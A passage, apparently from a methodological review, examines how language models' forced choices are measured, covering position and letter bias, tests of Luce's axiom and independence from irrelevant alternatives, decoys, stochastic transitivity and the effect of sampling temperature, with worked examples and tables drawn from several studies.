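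Estimating the pull once and applying it everywhere is much riskier. Subtracting the pull of 7.7 measured on Qwen3 14B's identical pairs from its trade-offs, where the average is 1.4, would leave a bias of about six logits towards B. Several methods nevertheless treat the pull as a constant. Zheng and colleagues estimate a prior probability for each letter from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and divide it out of the rest. They found that these priors carried over reasonably well between subjects, but they used exam questions, where exact ties should be rare. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, measure the bias with prompts that have no content. *DIAL* (2026), which calibrates models that judge the quality of texts, adds one order term per judge to the Luce rule for pairs.

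Sampling makes the problem worse. With a content gap of 0.8 and a pull of 7.7, the model would answer "B" about once in 5,000 draws in one layout and once in 1,000 in the other. Twenty replies to each would almost certainly all be "A", and we could learn nothing about the content from them. Buchanan and Foster can avoid this only where they can read the logits. For the proprietary models, they fit a single constant for the average pull towards "A", which again relies on the assumption that their placebo test undermines.

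The effect of order can differ even between groups of options within one task. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines tests in which models choose between texts, some of them written by language models. Order decided the choice on 8% to 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. For Llama 3.1 70B, order decided 72% of the items with the model's own product descriptions, but only 26% of those with descriptions by other models. In the raw figures, Llama therefore seemed to favour its own descriptions about 20 percentage points less than other models' descriptions. The difference almost vanished among items where Llama chose the same text in both orders.

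Position bias can also depend on the number of options. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found that Gemini 1.0 Pro had no position bias with two answers but strongly favoured the last ones with three or five. Longer answers amplified whatever bias a model had. Any test of IIA that adds an option to the prompt has to account for the change in position bias this may cause.

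Models differ in logit scale, so the size of a pull in logits does not show how much it matters. In Buchanan and Foster's estimates, one percentage point of expected return is worth 1.48 logits to Gemma 4 31B and only 0.039 to Llama 3.1 8B, before any penalty for risk. The average pull is therefore worth about 0.4 percentage points of return in Gemma and 4.5 in Llama. The pull of position is worth the most return in Llama, which has the best reflexivity score, and the least in Gemma, which is one of the models that scored zero.

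### Letters or positions

If A is always listed first, swapping the contents of A and B cannot separate the pull towards the letter from the pull towards the position. A researcher also has to list B above A in some prompts. Two ways of assigning the contents to the letters and two letter orders make four prompts. The pull towards the letter A is the average A-minus-B gap over all four. The pull towards the first position is half the difference between the average gap with A listed first and the average gap with A listed second.

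Zheng and colleagues gave early evidence that letters matter more than positions. They tested 20 models, all from 2023 or before, on exam questions. Llama 30B's accuracy rose from 53% to 68% when they moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41% when they moved them all to D. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, shuffling the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, barely reduced the imbalance between letters, from 5.5 to 5.1 on their measure. Removing the letters and having the model write out the answer reduced it to 1.0. They concluded that the main cause was a prior preference for certain letters, and that position effects were weaker and irregular.

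Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) challenged this in *When Benchmarks are Targets*. They repeated the shuffling test on 11 models and found that its effect varied too widely between models to rule out position bias. When they replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, the bias persisted and changed unpredictably. The removal test also changes two things at once, because without letters a researcher has to score the text of the answers instead of a label. When Alzahrani and colleagues kept the letters in the prompt and changed only the scoring, the bias still fell. Some of the drop that Zheng and colleagues attributed to removing the letters may therefore have come from the scoring.

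Jeong and colleagues tested Claude 3 Haiku with the option letters removed, with the option order randomised, and with both changes. They measured how far the model's choices departed from an even spread over the four positions. Removing the letters cut this figure from 0.019 to 0.010, and randomising the order cut it to 0.003. Making both changes cut it to 0.002, but accuracy fell from 68% to 24%, about the level of random guessing, so the even spread in that condition is not evidence of sound judgement.

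Results from 2026 point more towards position, though they come from tasks quite unlike exams:

- *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models as many as 160 options. They favoured the early ones, and continued to do so when the numbering was reversed.
- *When the Judge Acts* (2026) had a Qwen model pick the best of several images. With opaque two-character codes in place of letters, it chose the first image 52% of the time, against 28% for an even spread.
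- Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had models write multiple-choice questions and looked at where they put the correct answer. Removing the letters strengthened the pull towards first place.

The last result is the reverse of what Zheng and colleagues found for answering questions. Letters and positions both bias a model's choices, and which bias is stronger depends on the model and the task, so an experiment on preferences has to control for both. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) draws two random letters for each pair of options and asks about the pair in both orders. Each option keeps its letter when the order changes, so the position bias cancels within a pair, but the letter bias averages out only over many pairs.

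Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested models with billions to trillions of parameters. They found position bias noticeable mainly in small models and in languages other than English, and nearly absent in models that reason at length before answering. The bias can also be small when no answer is correct. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten responses to cultural dilemmas, and they chose the first response at most about 16% of the time, where an even spread would give 10%. That figure pools all the models, so opposite biases in different models may have cancelled out. In an experiment on choosing songs, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found stronger position bias in humans than in most of the models.

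### Whether "always A" means indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that the pull toward a label or position carries information. They interpret a model that answers "A" in both orders as indifferent between the options, since a forced choice gives it no other way to show indifference.

They asked 23 models to compare pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to reply with "A" or "B" only. They generally asked ten times at T = 1 in each order and pooled the counts. To these they fitted a version of Thurstone's random utility model, in which each outcome x has a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and variance σ²:

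P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Mazeika and colleagues consider the preferences coherent if the fitted utilities predict comparisons left out of the fitting.

On pairs with no clear winner, GPT-4o often answered "A" in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Pooling the orders turns either habit into a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better after pooling, across a wide range of models. They call this strong evidence that the habit reflects indifference. For example, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but it chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000.

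Pooling the two orders would improve the fit even if the pull towards "A" were meaningless, so the better fit does not support the claim. The utility model has no term for position, so any such pull makes the choices harder to predict until the orders are pooled. The example has the same weakness. Suppose GPT-4o had a constant pull of 5 logits towards "A", unrelated to indifference, and the following content gaps between the money and the car.

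| Money offered | Content gap, money over car | A-minus-B gap, money listed as A | A-minus-B gap, car listed as A | Usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −10 | −5 | 15 | the car both times |
| $3,000 | 1 | 6 | 4 | "A" both times |
| $10,000 | 10 | 15 | −5 | the money both times |

These invented numbers reproduce the whole pattern, even though the model is not indifferent at $3,000. With a content gap of 1, it would choose the money 73% of the time without the pull. Pooling the sampled answers would give 51%, so the data would show a moderate preference as a tie.

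If the pull is a default answer for ties, it should appear only as the options approach a tie, whereas a constant pull would not grow. Buchanan and Foster's placebo test supports the default-answer account in some models, since the pull in Qwen3 14B was more than five times as large between identical portfolios as on trade-offs. The test gives no such support for Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B. Because the pull varied so little with the difficulty of ordinary choices, the default seems to apply only at or very near an exact tie. A prompt that offers the same portfolio twice is also strange, and the strangeness itself may trigger a stock answer.

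A more direct test would be to offer a third answer, "no preference". If "always A" reflects indifference, a model should switch to "no preference" on the pairs that produce it and keep its answers on the others. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses a suitable format. It gives models moral dilemmas with "Equal" and "Depends" as extra answers, reports how often they choose these, and excludes them when ranking the models' values. Testing the claim would require comparing those neutral answers, pair by pair, with the order effects in the forced-choice version.

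*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a given item is among an agent's top choices when the agent's ranking contains ties. If the cut-off falls inside a tie, the correct answer is "uncertain". When the prompt no longer offered that answer, almost all of the uncertain replies became "yes" rather than splitting evenly between "yes" and "no". This shows that a forced choice can turn uncertainty into one fixed answer, as Mazeika and colleagues suppose. But the models were reasoning about someone else's preferences, and "yes" has a meaning, unlike the letter A.

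The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that some models fall back on a fixed letter when the content does not decide the choice. It does not show that the letter signals indifference, so not every "A, A" pair can be read as a tie. Even a true 50–50 split would not show why the model was split. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that forced comparisons erase the difference between being indifferent and being torn between conflicting considerations.

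The forced format may also change the preferences a study finds, though researchers disagree about the direction. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute. In one study it cites, models' answers to survey questions became closer to random once the researchers corrected for order and labels. In another, models showed stronger cultural leanings when they could answer freely.

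### Answers given in words

Researchers can avoid letter labels by having the model name the option it chooses. But the softmax assigns probability to strings of tokens, and several strings can name the same option. Suppose a model asked what to drink replies "coffee" with probability 0.35, "espresso" with probability 0.25 and "tea" with probability 0.40. It chooses some form of coffee 60% of the time, but a researcher who compares only the words "coffee" and "tea" will conclude that it prefers tea.

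Ari Holtzman and colleagues named this problem surface form competition in 2021, using "computer" and "PC" as their example. They corrected for it by dividing the probability of each answer by its probability after a short neutral prompt from the same domain, which adjusts for how common the answer's wording is. The resulting score measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer. Because the score is not the probability that the decoder will produce that answer, Luce's rule is not guaranteed to hold for it.

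Adding up the probabilities of all the variants, as Buchanan and Foster do for their labels, keeps the result tied to the decoder's sampling probabilities, but it works only if the researcher can list every variant. This is feasible for single letters, though not trivial. The Llama vocabulary has seven versions of "A", and one of them is the English article "a", so a reply that began with "a" as an ordinary word would be counted as choosing A. There is no complete list of synonyms and paraphrases.

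The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long description of an option usually scores lower than a short one. Researchers often compensate by averaging the log-probability per token, but that score also differs from the probability of sampling the answer. Alzahrani and colleagues compared three ways of scoring exam questions. Scoring the letter gave the highest accuracy and the most bias. Scoring the text of each answer with the full list in view reduced the bias but lowered accuracy somewhat. Scoring each answer without showing the others essentially eliminated the order effect, but models tended to do poorly, and in an experiment on preferences the model would no longer be choosing from a set of options.

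Even when the answer is a letter, the reply may start with another token, such as "I'd", "Sure" or an asterisk for bold type. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.06, "B" with probability 0.04 and "I'd" with probability 0.90, and that replies beginning with "I'd" go on to choose B 70% of the time. Comparing the two letters at the first token gives 60% for A. Over complete replies, the model chooses A with probability 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.33. The softmax rule holds exactly at every step, but the first-token comparison covers only the 10% of replies that start with a letter, and the other replies may favor a different option.

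In earlier chat models, the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the one in the written answer. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that this happened in more than 60% of cases for some models. Jeong and colleagues cite a related finding that answers taken from the written text are less sensitive to position than answers read from the logits. The effect of position may thus depend partly on where in the reply a researcher looks for the choice.

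Buchanan and Foster deal with this by starting the open-weight models' replies with "I choose Option", so that a letter is the natural next token. The first token then matches the written answer. But the model has to answer at once, and its choice may differ from the one it would make if it worded the reply itself.

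## Whether choices among described options satisfy Luce's axiom

Luce's axiom requires the logit gap due to two options' content to stay the same when other options are added to the menu. Masking a label token cannot test this, because the softmax keeps the odds between the remaining labels fixed. Adding or deleting an option in the text can test it, because the network then recomputes every logit and the gap may grow, shrink or change sign.

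### Buses and decoys

The best-known version of Debreu's objection to Luce uses a car and two buses instead of the pony and the two bicycles. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) note that Debreu's own 1960 example used two recordings of one piece of music, which others later replaced with a red bus and a blue bus. A sensible commuter who splits trips equally between driving and the red bus will not drive less because the company adds a blue bus that differs only in color. Each bus then gets a quarter of the trips, which doubles the odds of the car against the red bus and raises their log-odds by ln 2, or 0.69.

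A language model can behave like the sensible commuter. For instance, its logits could be 1 for both "car" and "red" in the first prompt, and 1.69 for "car" and 1 for both "red" and "blue" in the second. Violating Luce's axiom is reasonable here because the axiom gives the wrong answer when options are near-copies.

Decoys can cause a more serious violation of Luce's axiom. A decoy is an option that is worse in every respect than one of the others. For example, a portfolio with an 11% return and 22% risk is a decoy for one with a 12% return and 20% risk. It is not a decoy for a cautious portfolio with a 5% return and 10% risk, because its return is higher. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) reviews experiments in which adding such a decoy made people choose the option that beats it more often, which is called the attraction effect. This effect also violates regularity, a weaker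 condition than Luce's axiom, under which adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Any random utility model satisfies regularity if its utilities and noise stay the same when the menu grows.

People also show the effect when they can see the decoy but cannot choose it. In people this is a separate finding, but in a model that answers with one token it follows from the softmax, because masking the decoy's label while keeping its description in the prompt does not change the odds between the other two labels.

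*Measuring the Machine* (2026) found violations of Luce's axiom when it gave models questions from the World Values Survey. In its illustration, a model asked how important family is gives 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Deleting the answer "not at all important", which had hardly any probability, changes these figures to 75% and 15%. Masking that answer instead would have raised both figures slightly and in proportion, but deleting it lowers the odds from 12:1 to 5:1. The probability of "very important" also falls even though an option was removed, which violates regularity.

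### A dominated third portfolio

Buchanan and Foster tested IIA by adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on return and on risk. It was not a near-copy and it did not favour one portfolio by being worse than that one alone, so neither the buses nor the attraction effect gives a reason for the odds to move. Their index has the same form as the one for identical portfolios:

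I = 2/(1 + exp|D|)

D is the change in the log-odds gap between the two original portfolios, after correcting for position. The index is 1 if the gap does not change and approaches 0 as the change grows.

Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Solving the formula for |D| gives changes of about 2.7 and 0.16 logits, respectively. Each score is an average over many comparisons, so the conversion is rough and tends to underestimate the average change. For example, a model whose gap does not change in half the comparisons and changes by 5 logits in the rest would score about 0.51, which converts to 1.1 logits, although the average change is 2.5.

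The index also depends on the logit scale. If two models change their valuation of a portfolio by the same amount, the one that assigns more logits to each unit of value has the lower score. Dividing the converted changes by Buchanan and Foster's estimates of the logit scale expresses them in percentage points of expected return.

| Model | IIA index | Implied change in gap (logits) | Logits per point of return | Implied change (points of return) |
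|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 0.249 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.644 | 0.74 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.1 |

Gemma 4 has the worst index but the smallest change in value. Llama 3.1 8B has the best index, and only Gemma 2 has a larger change in value. Ranking models by the index therefore partly ranks them by logit scale.

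Sampling temperature has the same effect, because dividing the logits by T also divides D by T. A change of 2.73 logits gives an index of 0.12 at T = 1, 0.41 at T = 2 and less than 0.01 at T = 0.5. Buchanan and Foster kept T at 1 throughout, so temperature does not distort their comparison, but their scores would not apply to a system run at a different temperature.

One of their side experiments shows how much the logit scale matters. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to follow a nearly risk-neutral utility function, varying only the target for the logit scale. The last column of the table below gives what the index would be if the change in value had stayed the same as in the first version.

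| Target scale | Measured index | Implied change (logits) | Implied change (points of return) | Index if the change in value were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.948 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.948 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.496 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

Arithmetic alone would lower the index from 0.95 to 0.80. The rest of the drop reflects a larger change in value. Buchanan and Foster suggest that a larger scale makes the model more sensitive to each option's content, so adding a third option changes the values it assigns to the first two. They do not separate this effect from the arithmetic one, and each row comes from a single training run.

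Training can also produce IIA directly. Buchanan and Foster penalised the model whenever a dominated third portfolio changed the odds between the other two. On portfolios outside the training set, the index rose from 0.355 under their earlier training method to 0.948 for the nearly risk-neutral model, and from 0.587 to 0.800 for a more risk-averse one. All the models use the same softmax, so the difference comes from how the trained network scores options across prompts.

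Their explanation for the failures in the original models is less convincing. They write that IIA scores "covary strongly" with the scores for identical portfolios and suspect that sensitivity to position causes both kinds of failure. But the correlation across their twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemma 2 9B treated identical portfolios almost evenly (0.797) but did badly on IIA (0.327), while Ministral 3 8B scored 0.088 on identical portfolios and 0.824 on IIA. The wording of the prompt also affects the two scores differently. The compact format made Ministral treat identical portfolios much more evenly but raised its IIA score only slightly, to 0.860.

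Buchanan and Foster estimated the scores of the four OpenAI and Anthropic models, which run from 0.301 to 0.586, from 50 replies per prompt, so the scores contain sampling error. Because the index uses the absolute size of the change, random error in either direction lowers the score, and even a model that satisfied IIA perfectly would score below 1.

### The pre-registered test of Jev

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, dealt with this kind of error in a much larger experiment. They tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option rather than writing text. They registered five hypotheses and froze the materials and analysis code before making the first of 299,463 calls.

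Jev had to sort customer messages into 77 types of banking request or 150 other types of request, or news stories into four topics. For each text, the researchers took the correct label and the wrong label that Jev rated highest, and measured the log-odds between them before and after adding a third label. They averaged over both orders of the original two labels, and analysed shifts only on the 647 texts where both had a probability of at least 5%, since the odds are hard to measure when one probability is close to zero.

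Jev's answers vary slightly between identical calls, so the odds would change somewhat even if the third label had no effect. Rajput and colleagues ran every list twice, estimated the noise from the difference between the runs, and subtracted it from the squared change. The table shows the typical size of what remained (the root mean square) for the two sets of customer messages, and the average change toward the correct answer.

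| Added label | Typical change in log-odds | Average change towards the correct answer, added label last | Same, added label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news topic | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Similar to the correct answer | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Similar to the wrong answer | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | +0.57 |

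All the changes exceeded the noise of 0.15 to 0.17. Even the unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, changed the odds between the other two. This rules out a model that scores each label separately and then divides by the sum, because such a model would keep the odds fixed.

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer tests the bus example directly, with the correct answer as the car. Rajput and colleagues compared Luce's rule with elimination by aspects, a theory that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972. In that theory, the chooser picks a feature, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. Two copies have the same features, so they split their joint share and the rival's share stays the same. Before the paraphrase was added, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.656. Luce's rule predicts a fall to about 0.49,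 and elimination by aspects predicts no change. The actual figure was 0.640, close to Tversky's prediction. However, the paraphrase received only a third of the wrong answers' joint share, where the theory predicts half, so for Jev it was a substitute for the original wording but not an equal one.

Longer lists of options changed the odds more. When the added options were unrelated labels, the typical change rose from 0.26 with four options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255, and the odds shifted increasingly against the correct answer. When the added options came from the same set of labels, the typical change reached 0.80. Including up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions in the same call had no measurable effect on the choice, so the interference came from the list of options, not the extra text.

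The researchers also tried asking a separate yes/no question about each option. This made the scores almost independent of the list, but the highest-scoring option was correct 8.7 percentage points less often. They had predicted that separate questions would fix the dependence without reducing accuracy, and this was the only one of their five hypotheses that failed. Comparing the options with each other evidently helps Jev find the right answer, but it also breaks IIA.

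Results from two smaller models support this reading. Kev-4B scores each option separately, and its odds barely changed (0.01 to 0.03) and came close to Luce's prediction for the paraphrase. Qwen3.5-4B-Base is an ordinary language model that was given the whole list in its prompt, and its odds changed by 0.70 to 1.10, more than Jev's did. It was also the least accurate of the three, so some of its instability may be due to limited ability at the task.

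*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) also found that IIA failed in both of the other decision models it tested. Luce's rule allows the correct answer's probability on a long list to be calculated from separate comparisons with each rival, but the results were off by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. *Prism-1* (2026) points out that even networks designed to ignore the order of the options violate Luce's axiom if each score comes from tokens that have read the whole list. Its own model satisfies the axiom by scoring each option independently.

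It is uncertain how far these findings apply to preferences, because in a classification task the list of labels is also evidence about what each label means. "Card has not arrived" applies to fewer queries when "delivery date of card" is also listed, so a model that adjusts its odds for this reason is interpreting the labels correctly. In a choice between two portfolios, adding a third that is worse in every respect gives no such information about the first two.

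### Near-copies and decoys in language models

Bakshi and colleagues tested the bus example on language models acting as judges. Eight models answered 200 user prompts. Four judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, then picked the best of two or three answers by replying with one letter at T = 1. Some answers came from sibling models, such as two versions of Llama. The researchers compared a menu of two sibling answers and one unrelated answer with a menu in which another unrelated answer, of similar strength, replaced one of the siblings. Both menus had three answers, so the number of options could not explain any difference in the judges' choices.

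If Luce's rule held, the odds of the outsider against the remaining sibling would be the same on both menus. Pooled over prompts, the log-odds were 0.10 higher when both siblings were present (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), as the bus example predicts. But siblings tend to do well on the same prompts, so pooling can shift the odds even if the judge follows Luce's rule on each prompt. Within prompts, the shift was only 0.03 (interval −0.03 to 0.09). The within-prompt shift was clear for two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, at 0.12 each. An exact copy would shift the log-odds by 0.69 for a chooser like the sensible commuter, but siblings' answers are not exact copies, so a small effect is not surprising.

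The clearest evidence of an attraction effect comes from older models. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters and added a decoy candidate who was inferior to one of the two existing candidates. Both models then chose the candidate who was superior to the decoy more often. Warnings about the effect did not remove it, and irrelevant details such as the decoy's gender strengthened it. The Jev experiment rejected attraction in favour of similarity, but it is not a counterexample because its added labels were similar to an original label, not inferior versions of it.

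A model may also have learned the effect from the many published descriptions of it. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which tests whether language models can imitate individual consumers, guards against this by using newly written product choices. It examines both the attraction effect and the compromise effect, in which adding an extreme third option makes one of the original two look like the middle option.

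### Transitivity across prompts

Transitivity, like IIA, can fail only across prompts. Buchanan and Foster had each model compare three portfolios in pairs and measured how often the third comparison agreed with the first two, after correcting for position. Random choices would score 0.5. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, and the other models scored between 0.957 and 1.000.

These scores look much better than the ones for IIA, but the two indices measure different things. The transitivity score depends only on which option is ahead in each prompt, so it does not change with the logit scale or the temperature. It also does not reflect changes in the strength of a preference, which are all that the IIA index measures. A model can therefore have a perfect transitivity score and still be far from satisfying Luce's rule.

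When a model's answers vary, testing whether they violate transitivity requires a probabilistic standard, and the published standards differ widely. Suppose a model chooses x over y 60% of the time and y over z 60% of the time. The table shows how often it must choose x over z to satisfy each standard.

| Standard | Requirement | x over z |
|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | The odds multiply along the chain | exactly 69% |
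| Strong stochastic transitivity | The probability is at least as high as the larger of the other two | at least 60% |
| Weak utility model | One ranking predicts the more frequent choice in every pair | at least 50% |
| General random utility model | The choices are a mixture of consistent rankings | at least 20% |
| High certainty model | One ranking predicts at least 90% of the choices in every pair | already violated |

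In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the last three standards to moral choices. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned off. Each prompt described two wrongs that violated different moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or physical care, and asked for the number of the worse one. The seven principles made 21 pairs, and each pair was presented in both orders with six sets of descriptions, from severe to mild. The researchers read the probabilities from the first token, which gave them 60 sets of 21 probabilities across the five models.

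The weak utility model fitted 36 of the 60 sets, the general random utility model fitted 13, and the high certainty model fitted 8. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets passing the weakest single-ranking test and 6 passing the 90% test. The researchers conclude that most sets had weak or unstable orderings.

A single cycle among the 35 triples of principles is enough for a set to fail the weak utility test. If a model answered all 21 pairs by coin flip, only about one set in 400 would pass, so passing 60% of the time is strong evidence of some ordering. The 90% test has little to do with consistency, because a chooser who followed Luce's rule perfectly would fail it if any two principles were less than 2.2 logits apart. The mixture test is lenient when choices are close but strict when they are decisive. If a model always chooses x over y and y over z, every ranking in the mixture must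 put x above z, so the model must also choose x over z every time.

Position bias may also account for some of the failures, because Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately and did not cancel the bias. Suppose a model rates the wrongness of x, y and z at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 logits and adds 0.8 to whichever comes first. If x comes before y and z, and y before z, the model picks x over y and y over z by 0.2 each, but z over x by 0.4. These choices form a cycle even though the model's underlying ratings are fixed.

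Their results suggest that the order mattered a great deal. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the order changed the ranking or the set of violations. In one, Grok ranked harm to people's bodies as the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other.

When the researchers averaged the probabilities over all severities and both orders, four of the five models passed both the weak utility test and the mixture test, and ranked the principles similarly. Wasson and colleagues call this an artifact because for three of these models the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. But this averaging both reduces position bias, by combining orders, and mixes different questions, by combining severities. Testing each severity separately after cancelling the position bias would show how many of the cycles remain.

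*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* held the prompt wording and the order fixed and still found that all seven of its models violated strong stochastic transitivity more often than sampling noise could explain. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete. Giving each person a single score and adding independent noise cannot produce this pattern. Violations also occurred on questions of fact. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of American cities, 14% of the triples that included Denver broke the condition, against an average of 6%. Such violations can therefore come from confused knowledge as well as from conflicting values.

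When a language model's choice probabilities have to be estimated from sampled replies, a pair with a true probability near 50% can come out above or below 50% by chance, which can create apparent cycles. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) therefore uses Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a transitive model and an unrestricted one, instead of counting every apparent cycle as a violation.

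### What a failure rules out

In these experiments on sampled tokens, the softmax worked exactly as designed in every prompt. Taken together, however, the choices across prompts contradict the assumption that each option has one fixed value, multiplied by one fixed logit scale. A violation of IIA alone does not show which part of this assumption is wrong.

The pattern of changes can help identify their cause. If adding an option only lowers the logit scale, every gap between the old options shrinks by the same factor, so gaps of 4 and 1 might become 2 and 0.5. The model becomes less decisive, but its values stay the same. If the effect of position changes with the length of the list, the shift depends on where the options appear in the list. If the values change with the menu, the shift depends on what the new option is. Jev showed some of this last pattern. When the added label was listed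 last, a label similar to the wrong answer moved the odds towards the correct answer on average. A label similar to the correct answer moved the odds about as far, but in no clear overall direction.

A cycle is stronger evidence against fixed values than a change in the odds is. A varying logit scale can change the odds, but it cannot make a consistent ranking circular, because multiplying a gap in value by a positive number never changes its sign. Once the researcher has cancelled the position bias, a cycle means that the value of at least one option depended on what it was compared with. Buchanan and Foster found few cycles among portfolios, but large changes in the odds when the list grew. For the models they tested, a ranking estimated from pairs is fairly dependable, but the strength of a preference is comparable only between prompts with the same number and kind of options.

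## What temperature does to choice variability

How strong a preference looks in sampled answers also depends on the sampling temperature, which the experimenter usually sets. Dividing both logits by T divides the gap between them by T, and exponentiating turns that division into a power:

P(i)/P(j) = exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T) = [exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)]^(1/T)

Temperature therefore raises the odds of any one token against another to the power 1/T. In the breakfast example, the odds of "coffee" against "tea" are 2.72 to 1 at T = 1. They become 7.39 to 1 (the square) at T = 0.5 and 1.65 to 1 (the square root) at T = 2. A number above one stays above one when raised to any positive power, so temperature never changes which of two tokens is more likely.

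Temperature changes how often the model contradicts itself. Suppose a model answers the same two-option question twice and picks the higher-scoring option with probability p each time. The answers disagree if it picks that option exactly once, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The table shows this probability for a logit gap of 1.

| T | Odds | Probability of the higher-scoring option | Chance that two repeats disagree |
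|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 to 1 | 0.993 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 to 1 | 0.881 | 21% |
| 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.731 | 39% |
| 2 | 1.65 to 1 | 0.622 | 47% |

The chance of disagreement approaches 50% at high temperatures and is zero under greedy decoding. The network and its logits are the same in all four rows, but someone who saw only the replies would say the model had a firm preference in the first row and almost none in the last.

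Researchers often repeat each question ten times. At T = 0.2, about 93% of these batches would be unanimous, while at T = 2 the lower-scoring option would win a majority in about 13% of them. A high temperature can therefore reverse the ranking observed in a small sample, even though it doesn't change which option is more probable.

High temperatures also produce more invalid replies. Suppose "A" and "B" have logits of 15 and 14, and each of 100,000 other tokens has a logit of 0. The other tokens together have a probability of 2% at T = 1 and 97% at T = 2. The odds between "A" and "B" still follow the formula, but at T = 2 the experimenter would have to discard nearly every reply or mask the other tokens.

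### Matching a human rate of inconsistency

People also sometimes choose differently when they face the same choice twice. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (1994), John Hey and Chris Orme had people choose between the same pairs of gambles on two occasions, and about a quarter of the answers changed.

An experimenter can make a language model match that rate by choosing T. For a single pair of options, a 25% chance of disagreement requires p = 0.854, which is a log-odds gap of 1.76. T must therefore equal the logit gap divided by 1.76. The table applies this to two portfolios whose values differ by the equivalent of one percentage point of return, using the logit scales that Buchanan and Foster estimated.

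| Model | Logit gap | Disagreement at T = 1 | T that gives 25% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 30% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 48% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 50% | 0.02 |

An experimenter can set the temperature so that each model is as inconsistent as a person on this pair, so a match is not evidence that the model chooses as people do. The pattern across many pairs would be more informative, because temperature is the only number the experimenter can adjust. At the temperature that gives 25% disagreement for a logit gap of 1, the formula implies 41% for a gap of 0.5 and 1% for a gap of 3. If people's reversals were spread across easy and hard choices differently than the formula implies, no single temperature would reproduce them.

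The causes of the variation also differ. A person's answers may change between two sessions because they reconsider, misread a question or remember an earlier answer, while a model's one-token answers to a fixed prompt vary only because of the random number generator.

### What sampled choices identify

Because T divides the logit gap, sampled choices reveal the logit scale κ only as the ratio κ/T. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio model, the value of a portfolio is

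V = μ − βR

where μ is the expected return and β is the degree of risk aversion. R is the variance plus the square of the expected return. The log-odds of one portfolio against another are then

(κ/T)·Δμ − (κβ/T)·ΔR

where Δ stands for the difference between the two portfolios. Fitting this formula to a set of choices gives two coefficients, κ/T and −κβ/T. Dividing the second by the first and changing the sign gives β, because κ and T both cancel. A researcher can therefore estimate how much return a model would give up to avoid risk without knowing the temperature.

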